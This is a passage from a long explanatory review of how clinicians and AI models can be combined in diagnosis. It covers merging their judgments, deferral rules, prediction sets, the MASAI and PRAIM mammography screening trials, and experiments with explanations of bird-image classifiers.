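A model can therefore be somewhat weaker than a second person and still be the better partner. With these correlations, the formula for unequal partners puts the break-even point at roughly four fifths of the person's signal strength. But across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs won only within a fairly narrow band of differences in accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, whose accuracy was low, did not always beat pairing two people. The theory predicts a wider band when the correlation is zero, but the band is still limited.

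Steyvers and colleagues also measured what confidence ratings contribute. At the highest noise level, combining labels alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both partners' confidence and a correction for the labels each tends to confuse raised this to 74.8%. People's own ratings added only one percentage point when everything else was already included, but they are easy to collect.

### Merging the diagnoses of doctors and language models

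In general medicine, doctors choose among tens of thousands of possible diagnoses rather than sixteen classes of photograph, and they write their answers in their own words. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested merging judgments under those conditions. The study, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on case descriptions. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses from the same descriptions.

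Before merging the lists, the researchers had to determine which answers meant the same disease. They extended a method from *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, which matches free text to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives each disease one code and a list of synonyms. Software standardised the wording and found exact matches for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. A language model trained on medical text then assigned each remaining answer to the entry closest in meaning. The two methods agreed on 99.4% of the answers that had an exact match, but this gives little evidence of how well the language model handled the answers without one, which are harder to match.

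The merging rule is simpler than the Bayesian one. A diagnosis scores 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, and each score is multiplied by a weight for whoever made the list. The program adds up each diagnosis's scores and ranks the diagnoses by total. If a physician and two models with equal weights each put a different disease first but all put pericarditis second, pericarditis scores 1.5 and ranks above the other three diseases, which score 1 each. Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

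Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the merged list of all five beat 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model, the weakest most and the strongest least. Adding one model improved both individual physicians and groups. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. Adding either of the two best models to a group helped more than adding another physician.

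Combining physicians with models helped because they missed different diagnoses. The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. A physician could therefore supply the diagnosis that a model missed in at least a tenth of all cases, whichever model was used. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. The models added less to a group of five physicians, which missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases. The models listed it in 17% to 32% of those.

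The physicians in these groups diagnosed the cases alone in an app. The researchers later assembled them into groups of up to five on a computer and calculated what each group's merged list would have been. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the groups as simulated. No physician had to act on a merged list, and no patient was involved. The platform's editors may also favour instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

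Newer models may leave less for a person to add. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with lay people on questions that ranged from reading comprehension to detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the answer most people chose was correct on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, but a rule that chose between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Lay people are a poor stand-in for physicians, but any rule that relies on a model's confidence would have the same problem.

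### When the same feature misleads both

Like the twenty-questions program, the Bayesian rule assumes that the person's answer is independent of the model's once the true label is known. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends this assumption for easy cases, where people's mistakes are mostly random, but notes that it fails if person and model share a weakness, such as being misled by the same visual artefact.

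A melanoma can look smooth and even, like a mole. Suppose the model gives such a lesion a 20% probability of being malignant, and the clinician from the earlier example answers "benign". The rule combines these into a probability of 6%. But if her answer rests on the same smooth look that the model has already used, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20%. Among 100 such patients, 20 would have cancer, but the expected number based on the combined probability would be about 6. A clinic that used the combined probability and took biopsies only above 10% would miss all 20 cancers.

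A person who combines the answers in her head can make the same mistake, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. They distinguish two problems with overlapping evidence. The model's answer is less useful, and the person then counts the shared part twice. Neither problem occurs when there is no overlap.

Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much the person's and the model's labels on ImageNet-16H still had in common once the true label was known. The overlap was modest. For VGG-19 it was 0.12 at the lowest noise level and 0.31 at the highest, on a scale where 0 means independence. It was greatest on the images that were hardest for both. This is a worry for medicine, where difficult cases are the main reason to want a second opinion.

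In June 2026 Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, if the independence assumption holds, the rule's merged probability preserves the model's calibration but not the clinician's. For example, a dermatologist may be excellent on lesions of the face and mediocre on those of the scalp, but her confusion matrix contains only her average performance. The merged probability therefore gives her judgment too little weight on faces and too much on scalps.

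They also proved that merging can make a perfect model's predictions worse. Suppose the model already gives the true probability for every image and the clinician sees only the same image. Her answer adds no information, but the rule still changes the probability whenever her answers are informative in general, so the merged probability must be wrong for some images.

Experiments agreed with the theory. On ImageNet-16H, where people and the network see the same picture, the best-calibrated version of the network never produced the best merged predictions. Merging can still improve on both partners, so this result is compatible with the gains that Kerrigan and colleagues found. Nalisnick and colleagues also used HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, with computer programs to simulate the clinician. The best-calibrated network gave the best merged predictions when the simulated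 clinician had only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, but the worst-calibrated version gave the highest merged accuracy when the simulated clinician was a copy of the network. Real dermatologists see both the image and the patient, and the simulation closest to that gave a result between these two.

Merging is therefore safest when the clinician contributes information that is not in the image. A clinic could ensure this by having her record a diagnosis from the history and examination before she sees the scan, but it would lose anything she might have noticed in the scan.

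The alternative is to measure the overlap and correct for it. Steyvers and colleagues estimate the correlation from past cases as part of their model, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies the same method to language models. This method requires records of the clinician's answer, the model's answer and the true diagnosis for the same patients.

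Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, explain why such records matter. Take any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it does worse than the least accurate party. A contrived set of 140 patients shows how.

| Clinician's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Patients | Of whom ill |
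|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 80 | 36 |

The clinician and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the clinician gives an 80% chance of illness, 40 are ill, and of the 90 to whom she gives 40%, 36 are ill. The same is true of the model. Either of them alone classifies 94 patients correctly. Averaging their probabilities gives 60% whenever they disagree, which labels all 20 of those patients ill when they are all healthy, so only 84 patients are classified correctly overall. Following the more confident of the two has the same result, and so does the Bayesian rule. Anyone with records of both sets of answers would see that the patients they disagree on here are healthy, and could classify 104 correctly.

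Such records can also show when a clinician is worth consulting. According to *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists reading 500 chest X-rays were no more accurate on average than eight leading algorithms. The paper describes a method for finding subsets of X-rays in which the radiologists' answers are still likely to add information.

### The price of two readings

Combining judgments requires both the clinician and the model to read every case in full. In breast screening programmes that already pay for two radiologists, a model can replace one of them and reduce the workload. Elsewhere, the clinician has to read without the model's marks and loses any time they would have saved. Zöller and colleagues suggest calling in a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. This saves the second physician's time, but to save the first's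 as well, a hospital would need deferral, which sends some cases to the model alone.

Somebody must also act on the result. In the skin-lesion example, the clinician thought the lesion benign, the model put the risk at 70%, and the patient hears 35%, which neither the clinician nor the model proposed. If the patient asks where that number comes from, the doctor would have to describe a calculation involving her past mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues themselves warn that an opaque merging rule could reduce people's trust and autonomy and eventually lead them to disengage. Such a rule also fits badly with the professional duty to stand behind a diagnosis, since the doctor would be answering for a figure calculated by discounting her opinion.

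The basic formula discounts a doctor's answer by the same amount every time. If she answers "benign" because she has just read the biopsy report, the formula still assumes that she says "benign" for 20% of malignant lesions. A confidence rating would help. So would letting one party normally decide and the other step in only when certain, which is the one exception that the theorem of Peng and colleagues allows. But this is safe only if the party who steps in is never wrong when certain, and in the bird experiments of Collins and colleagues, people often rounded high probabilities up to certainty.

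## The case for dividing cases between clinician and model

In the delegation workflow, each case, or each step of a case, goes to the clinician or the model, whichever handles it better, and some cases may go to the model alone.

The best-known advocates of this view in radiology are Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they criticised the "assistive" approach, in which a radiologist and a model examine the same images and the radiologist combines their opinions. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, they attribute its disappointing results partly to radiologists sometimes discounting the model's correct findings ("automation neglect") and sometimes accepting its wrong ones ("automation bias"). They propose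 giving radiologists and models "complementary yet separate responsibilities".

They propose three ways of doing this, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes:

- AI-first sequential model. The AI does the early work, such as gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
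- Doctor-first sequential model. The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI does other tasks, such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- Case allocation model. The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

In these sequences the clinician and the model do different jobs, whereas in ordinary model-first and clinician-first reading they both answer the same diagnostic question. If only one of them answers a question, the other isn't at risk of trusting that answer too much or too little. This reasoning works best when they divide whole cases between them. When they split the work within a case, a radiologist who relies on a summary of the patient's records still has to trust that it left out nothing important, and an omitted earlier cancer may be harder to notice than a wrong mark on a scan.

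Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They expect a hospital to use different arrangements in different situations. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI look at chest X-rays first overnight, but let the doctor go first when teaching residents. They argue for case allocation in their editorial but don't test it, and they call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

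### When to hand over a case

Deferral is a rule that sends each case either to the model or to a person. The ideal rule sends a case to the clinician when her expected loss on it is lower than the model's. Expected loss is the sum of the harms from each possible error, each multiplied by its probability. A hospital can also add a penalty for using her time, as Pugnana and colleagues did when they let a model request concept values.

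Suppose a screening programme counts a missed cancer as a loss of 50 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. Its radiologist detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and these rates are the same whatever probability the model gives. The table covers three women and leaves out the cost of reading.

| Model's probability of cancer | Model's better option | Model's expected loss | Radiologist's expected loss | Who decides |
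|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clear | 0.05 | 0.11 | Model |
| 3% | Recall | 0.97 | 0.40 | Radiologist |
| 20% | Recall | 0.80 | 2.08 | Model |

Clearing the first woman without a reading has an expected loss of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. The radiologist would miss fewer cancers among women like her but would also recall a tenth of the healthy ones, so a reading has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.2 × 50 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.11. With these numbers, the radiologist should read the mammograms for which the model's estimated probability of cancer is between about 0.25% and 8%. The model should clear the women below that range and recall those above it.

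The range depends on a value judgment as well as accuracy. If the programme gave a missed cancer a weight of 500, the model could clear only women whose probability of cancer was below about 0.025%.

Developers can add a deferral rule to a finished model, or they can train the model and the rule together, an approach called learning to defer. Joint training changes what the model learns, because training no longer penalizes its errors on the cases it hands over. In an invented set of 100 cases, 60 are typical and 40 are atypical. A clinician correctly diagnoses 45 of the typical cases and 36 of the atypical ones, so the rule sends her the atypical ones.

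| Model | Typical cases right (of 60) | Atypical cases right (of 40) | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to work alone | 54 | 30 | 84 | 90 |
| Trained to defer | 58 | 20 | 78 | 94 |

The second model has used its limited capacity on the typical cases. With it, the team makes four more correct diagnoses, but the model alone makes six fewer. That loss matters when the clinician is away or the rule wrongly sends an atypical case to the model. The model is also right on only half of the cases it hands over, so it would be unwise to show the clinician its answers on them. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe a similar weakness in research on learning to defer, where models tend to do well only on cases where they are highly confident.

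### Early medical versions

Deferral can achieve complementarity even when the model is worse than the clinician overall. Leibig and colleagues showed this on past German mammograms with an approach they called decision referral, in which the model classified the examinations where its confidence was high and radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results for one setting.

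| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The best-known early system is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, so it avoids the problem of joint training. CoDoC learns from past cases for which a hospital has the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the model, and defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

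On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing no more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. Both results were calculated from past records, so they do not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the deferred cases.

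Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a similar calculation on newer data by Moshina and colleagues, who studied 30,724 Norwegian examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations that a commercial model rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found.

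### Letting the model shorten the list

A prediction set divides the work within a case. The model removes the unlikely diagnoses, and the clinician chooses from those that remain. Developers usually build the list with a method called conformal prediction:

1. They take past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
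2. They choose how often the list may omit the true diagnosis, for example 10% of the time, and find the score that about 90% of the past cases do not exceed.
3. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

Suppose there are 99 past cases and the 90th-smallest score is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a skin lesion with probabilities of 45% for melanoma, 30% for seborrhoeic keratosis, 20% for a mole and 5% for anything else, the clinician chooses among the first three. If the model instead gives a mole a probability of 95%, the list has one entry and the model has in effect made the diagnosis.

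The 90% is an average over all patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones. For a rare disease, the list may omit the true diagnosis much more often.

Designers also have to decide whether the clinician may choose a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a strict system, which forbade other answers, with a lenient one, which only encouraged people to stay within the list. They had 2,751 people label photographs from ImageNet-16H and collected 194,407 answers to 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a list. People were more accurate with the strict system.

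If 95 of 100 lists contain the right label, choosing a label outside the list is always wrong in those 95 cases and can help only in the other five. Being allowed to leave the list therefore benefits a person only if she can recognise most of those five cases and rarely leaves the list in the other 95.

Shorter lists make the choice easier but omit the right answer more often, so the best length depends on the people using them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the best length by experiment. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. They could therefore use each answer to learn about lists the person had not seen, which made the search much faster. The resulting lists worked better than those from an earlier method based on a theoretical model of how people choose.

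Some medical evidence suggests that lists help. Google built a tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and the patient's history, and Jain and colleagues found that it improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. But forbidding other answers is a much bigger step in a clinic than in a photograph experiment, because the strict system would force a doctor to choose a diagnosis from the list even if she knew something that ruled out all of them.

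### Patients whom the list would harm

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say a system causes counterfactual harm when a person who was right unaided would have been wrong using it. A system that requires people to choose from a list of options can cause this harm even if it raises average accuracy.

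Suppose a clinician diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients correctly on her own. For 30 of those 800, the list omits the true diagnosis, so she would now be wrong. Among the 200 patients she misdiagnosed, the list contains the true diagnosis for 150 and helps her find it for 90 of those. Her total rises from 800 to 860, but 30 patients she would have diagnosed correctly without the system now get a wrong diagnosis.

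Harm is easy to calculate if shortening a list of diagnoses never makes a clinician miss a correct one that remains on it. Harm then occurs only when the clinician would be right unaided and the list omits the correct diagnosis, as happens for 3% of these patients. A hospital can estimate how often this would occur from its clinicians' unaided answers before anyone uses the system on patients.

Nobody can check that assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done in the same case with a different list. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also tried assuming only that a shorter list containing the correct diagnosis makes people at least as accurate on average. Experiments can test this weaker assumption, but it only places the harm between 3% and 18%. The upper limit is so high because it adds all 150 patients whom the clinician misdiagnosed when working alone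 and whose lists contained the correct diagnosis. A hospital that had promised to keep harm below 5% could not tell from this range whether it had done so.

Their method lets developers cap average harm and then finds the lists that stay within the cap. In tests with people's real answers, they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Under a strict cap, the system may have to use longer lists, which omit the true diagnosis less often but help the clinician less when they include it.

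### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Breast-cancer screening is the main real-world test of dividing cases between clinician and model. It produces large numbers of similar images, most of them normal, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or conventional double reading. In the AI group, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The model also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

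*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Replacing two readings with one could have reduced their reading by at most 50%.

Detecting more cancers is not enough to show that screening works better, since some of them might never have made the woman ill. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Screening missed these cancers, or they grew quickly afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI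 and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the totals at 82 and 93.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so headlines that AI "cuts" them by 12% overstate the evidence. Interval cancers in the AI group were also less often large or of an aggressive type, but Gommers and colleagues report those differences only descriptively.

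Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's sensitivity is essentially the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have found many of the remaining extra cancers, and finding them earlier would be a real benefit, but some may be overdiagnosed cancers that would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The European panel reasonably takes this as a sign of real benefit, but two years of follow-up is too short to confirm it.

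MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with a model can replace two radiologists for most women. But the model both set the number of readers and marked the images, so the trial doesn't show how much sorting the cases contributed. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether the model can decide alone.

### Normal tags and second looks in Germany

The German PRAIM study used a system closer to Leibig and colleagues' decision referral. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists normally read each examination, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman.

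The model intervened at the two ends of its risk scale. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used what the researchers called a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without help. If she judged them normal, an alert showed her the suspicious region, and she could change her decision or keep it. The model gave no advice on the examinations in between.

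In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of the cancers found in the group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 53,000 | about 53,000 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
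| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 (early analysis) | 20 (early analysis) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | left to follow-up | left to follow-up |

The PRAIM rates need more caution because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used the AI software for the tagged examinations and their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained easier cases. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways, including a test with an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect and showed almost none. The correction looks sound,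 but MASAI's randomisation protects better against this kind of bias.

Unlike in MASAI, more than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never spread. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious worry in PRAIM, at least until the researchers can count the interval cancers.

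Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on one without any advice. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations. This result is hypothetical, but it is the strongest argument in PRAIM for leaving normal mammograms to the model.

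Britain is preparing a larger test, a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites in which software replaces the second radiologist (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the software will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Records of each clinician

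The ideal deferral rule requires an estimate of how likely this clinician is to be wrong on this kind of case. Paat and Shen's method, which picks the best group of experts for each image, similarly needs a table of every expert's past errors. Such records are hard to collect for a rare disease. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year sees about 30 cancers. If she detects 80% of them, her true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%, and 30 cases are far too few to estimate it separately for each type of cancer.

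How much this matters depends on which cases the model decides. In the invented screening programme, the model should clear women whose probability of disease is below 0.3% if the radiologist's sensitivity is 65%, and below 0.2% if it is 95%. This cut-off changes little because it depends mainly on the radiologist's false alarms, which the programme can measure well because it screens thousands of healthy women. The cut-off for recalling a woman without a reading changes much more, from 5% to 26%. Clearing normal cases is therefore much easier to delegate than deciding on suspicious ones.

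MASAI and PRAIM avoided the problem by using the same cut-offs for every radiologist. This is practical, but it means that deferral no longer matches each case to the particular clinician.

### Changes in patients and practice

A rule tuned on past cases can also become wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography model at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where the model did not influence care. The new cases differed from those used in development (a distribution shift), and the researchers had to reset the cut-offs. Software updates can also change the scores to which a cut-off applies, and the manufacturer updated the AI models three times during PRAIM.

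Delegation also changes the clinician's work. If radiologists in PRAIM had stopped reading the tagged examinations, the cancer rate among those they still read would have been about 14 per 1,000, up from 6. Error rates measured on the old mix of cases may not hold for a more difficult one, and radiologists who rarely see normal images may lose skill.

Some cases will always need a person because the model cannot process them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, the model's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations it received, and a computer fault kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching it. A programme that cut its radiologists to match the model's theoretical savings would have had nobody to read these women's images.

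### Mammograms that nobody reads

If a new scanner made the model overlook certain tumours, radiologists reading the same images might notice within days. If no radiologist read those images, the programme would learn of the problem from interval cancers, months or years later.

Reading a random sample of the cleared mammograms would be a weak check on the model. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or about one in 7,700. A 10% sample of those examinations would contain about two such cancers. If the model began to miss twice as many, the sample would contain about four, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Watching for sudden changes in the model's scores would be faster, but would not show whether the model had missed any cancers.

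The radiologist's check that delegation removes may already be weaker than it appears. Radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group and about 23 in the control group, where they read without the AI software. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which software to use, so the tag may not explain the difference. But Eisemann and colleagues suggest that "normal" tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. The same bias could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer during a 16-second reading.

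## Does steering the model help? Experiments with bird images

If steering helps, people who can change what a model uses should decide better than people who can only read its output. Four sets of experiments with bird photographs are relevant, three of them from largely the same team at Auburn University. Two compared static explanations, which are fixed displays of why the model gave its answer, and two let people edit what the model used. The first two matter here because a good static explanation can already help people more than the model's label alone, and editing is worth building only if it improves on that.

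### Explanations made of matching patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a classifier called CHM-Corr that can show the evidence it used. It identifies a bird by comparing the new photograph with labelled training photographs:

1. It shortlists the 50 training photographs that look most like the new one overall.
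2. It divides the new photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and finds the matching patch in each shortlisted photograph, for example beak for beak.
3. It discards unimportant patches and scores each shortlisted photograph by its five most similar pairs.
4. It re-ranks the shortlist by these scores and picks the most common species among the top 20.

The model's confidence is the share of those 20 photographs that show the chosen species. If 12 show cardinals, the model predicts "cardinal" with 60% confidence.

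Participants saw the new photograph, the model's label and confidence, and up to five training photographs of the predicted species with the matching patches marked. They then said whether the label was right. Each person judged 30 photographs from a set in which half the labels were wrong. Other groups of about 60 people each did the same task with different displays or classifiers.

People who saw the marked patches judged 69.7% of the bird labels correctly. A group that saw CHM-Corr's example photographs without the marks scored 65.7%, and a group that saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary neural network scored 65.5%. The marks seem to have helped people mainly to spot wrong labels. People who saw them rejected 53% of wrong labels, compared with 41% in the group that saw only a label and confidence, though that group was judging a different model's mistakes.

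The result was reversed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. People who saw only the ordinary network's label scored 81.6%, while CHM-Corr's users scored 77.2%. Each group judged different images, so the explanations may not have caused the difference, but people who already know what a tow truck looks like have little to learn from five examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also reported complementarity on both collections. They calculated this separately, using a form of deferral in which the model's answer counted when its confidence was high and people's answers counted otherwise. With CHM-Corr, the team scored 87.9% on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the model alone, and 86.3% on birds, compared with 85.5%. Averaged over the four classifiers in the study, the gain was 2.11 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.02 on birds. The ordinary network, which offered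 no explanation, had the best team score on both collections, so the explanations cannot have produced the complementarity.

Even CHM-Corr's small gain on birds is uncertain. In the calculation, people judged about 13% of the photographs. Rejecting the model's label on all of these would have been correct for about 59%. People were correct for 64%, but that figure comes from the balanced experiment, where low-confidence labels were wrong more often than in the full collection, so the two percentages describe different mixes of cases. A correct "no" also counts as a success in these scores, although it leaves the bird unidentified.

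### Showing the likely alternatives

Even with marked patches, people accepted nearly half of the wrong labels, possibly because all the examples came from the predicted species. If a model mistakes another tern species for a Caspian tern, five photographs of Caspian terns will look like good evidence to anyone who doesn't know how similar terns are.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a display of "probable-class nearest neighbours", which shows the closest training photograph from each of the model's five most probable species. One group of 33 people saw five examples of the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one example of each of the five most probable species. Everyone judged 30 photographs, and about half the labels were wrong.

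| | Examples of the predicted species only | Examples of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All judgments correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The alternative species reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. They made people more suspicious in general, but they also helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. If the first group had rejected more labels at random until it accepted only 80% of the right ones, it would have caught about 32% of the wrong ones, whereas the second group caught 49%.

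At these rates, the display raises accuracy only if more than about 29% of the model's labels are wrong, but the model in this experiment was wrong on about 11% of the full test set.

Some of the benefit doesn't require a person. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to compare the new photograph with examples of the likely species, and used its scores to re-rank the model's answers. This raised the model's accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%. The participants judged this improved model, after re-ranking had already corrected its easier mistakes.

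### Letting people choose the patches

In PCNN the designers decide which comparisons people see, but someone looking at a red bird may have a more specific question, such as whether the model would still classify it as a summer tanager if it took the beak into account. CHM-Corr++, a 2024 editable version of CHM-Corr, lets people test this by selecting patches on the 7 by 7 grid. The model then recomputes its answer from those patches and shows the new matches. In one example, the model classified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, and changed its answer to cardinal when the user added the beak.

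Nguyen and colleagues tested this tool with 18 volunteers. The volunteers made 1,400 decisions, 560 with CHM-Corr's static explanations and 840 with editable ones. Half of the model's answers were wrong. When they could edit the explanations, volunteers tried an average of 1.93 new selections per photograph before accepting or rejecting the model's original answer.

| | Static explanation | Editable explanation |
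|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Model originally right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Model originally wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

Editing made almost no difference. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 75% of such experiments (p = 0.749). But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the scores are compatible with effects from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six. The real range is wider, because the test treated 70 batches of 20 decisions as independent, although only 18 people made them.

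The results also depended on what the model did after an edit.

| Original answer | After editing | Volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right answer | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.43% |

Volunteers did worst when the model repeated a wrong answer. An answer that stays the same when the evidence changes looks robust. That inference is reasonable, because the averages suggest that the model kept its answer in roughly three quarters of the cases where it was right and in fewer than half of those where it was wrong.

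But an answer can also stay the same because the model cannot reach the right one. Selecting patches only re-ranks the 50 photographs on CHM-Corr's shortlist. If none of them shows the right species, no selection can produce the right answer, and getting the same label again is not evidence that it is correct. Changing answers can be unhelpful for the same reason. With one chipping sparrow, a user's edits changed the model's answer from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, vesper and Savannah sparrow, but never to chipping sparrow.

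Nguyen and colleagues offer this limit of the classifier as one of two explanations for the lack of benefit. The other is that the birds were so easy to see that the model was usually using the right part of the image already. They expect editing to help more in cluttered scenes.

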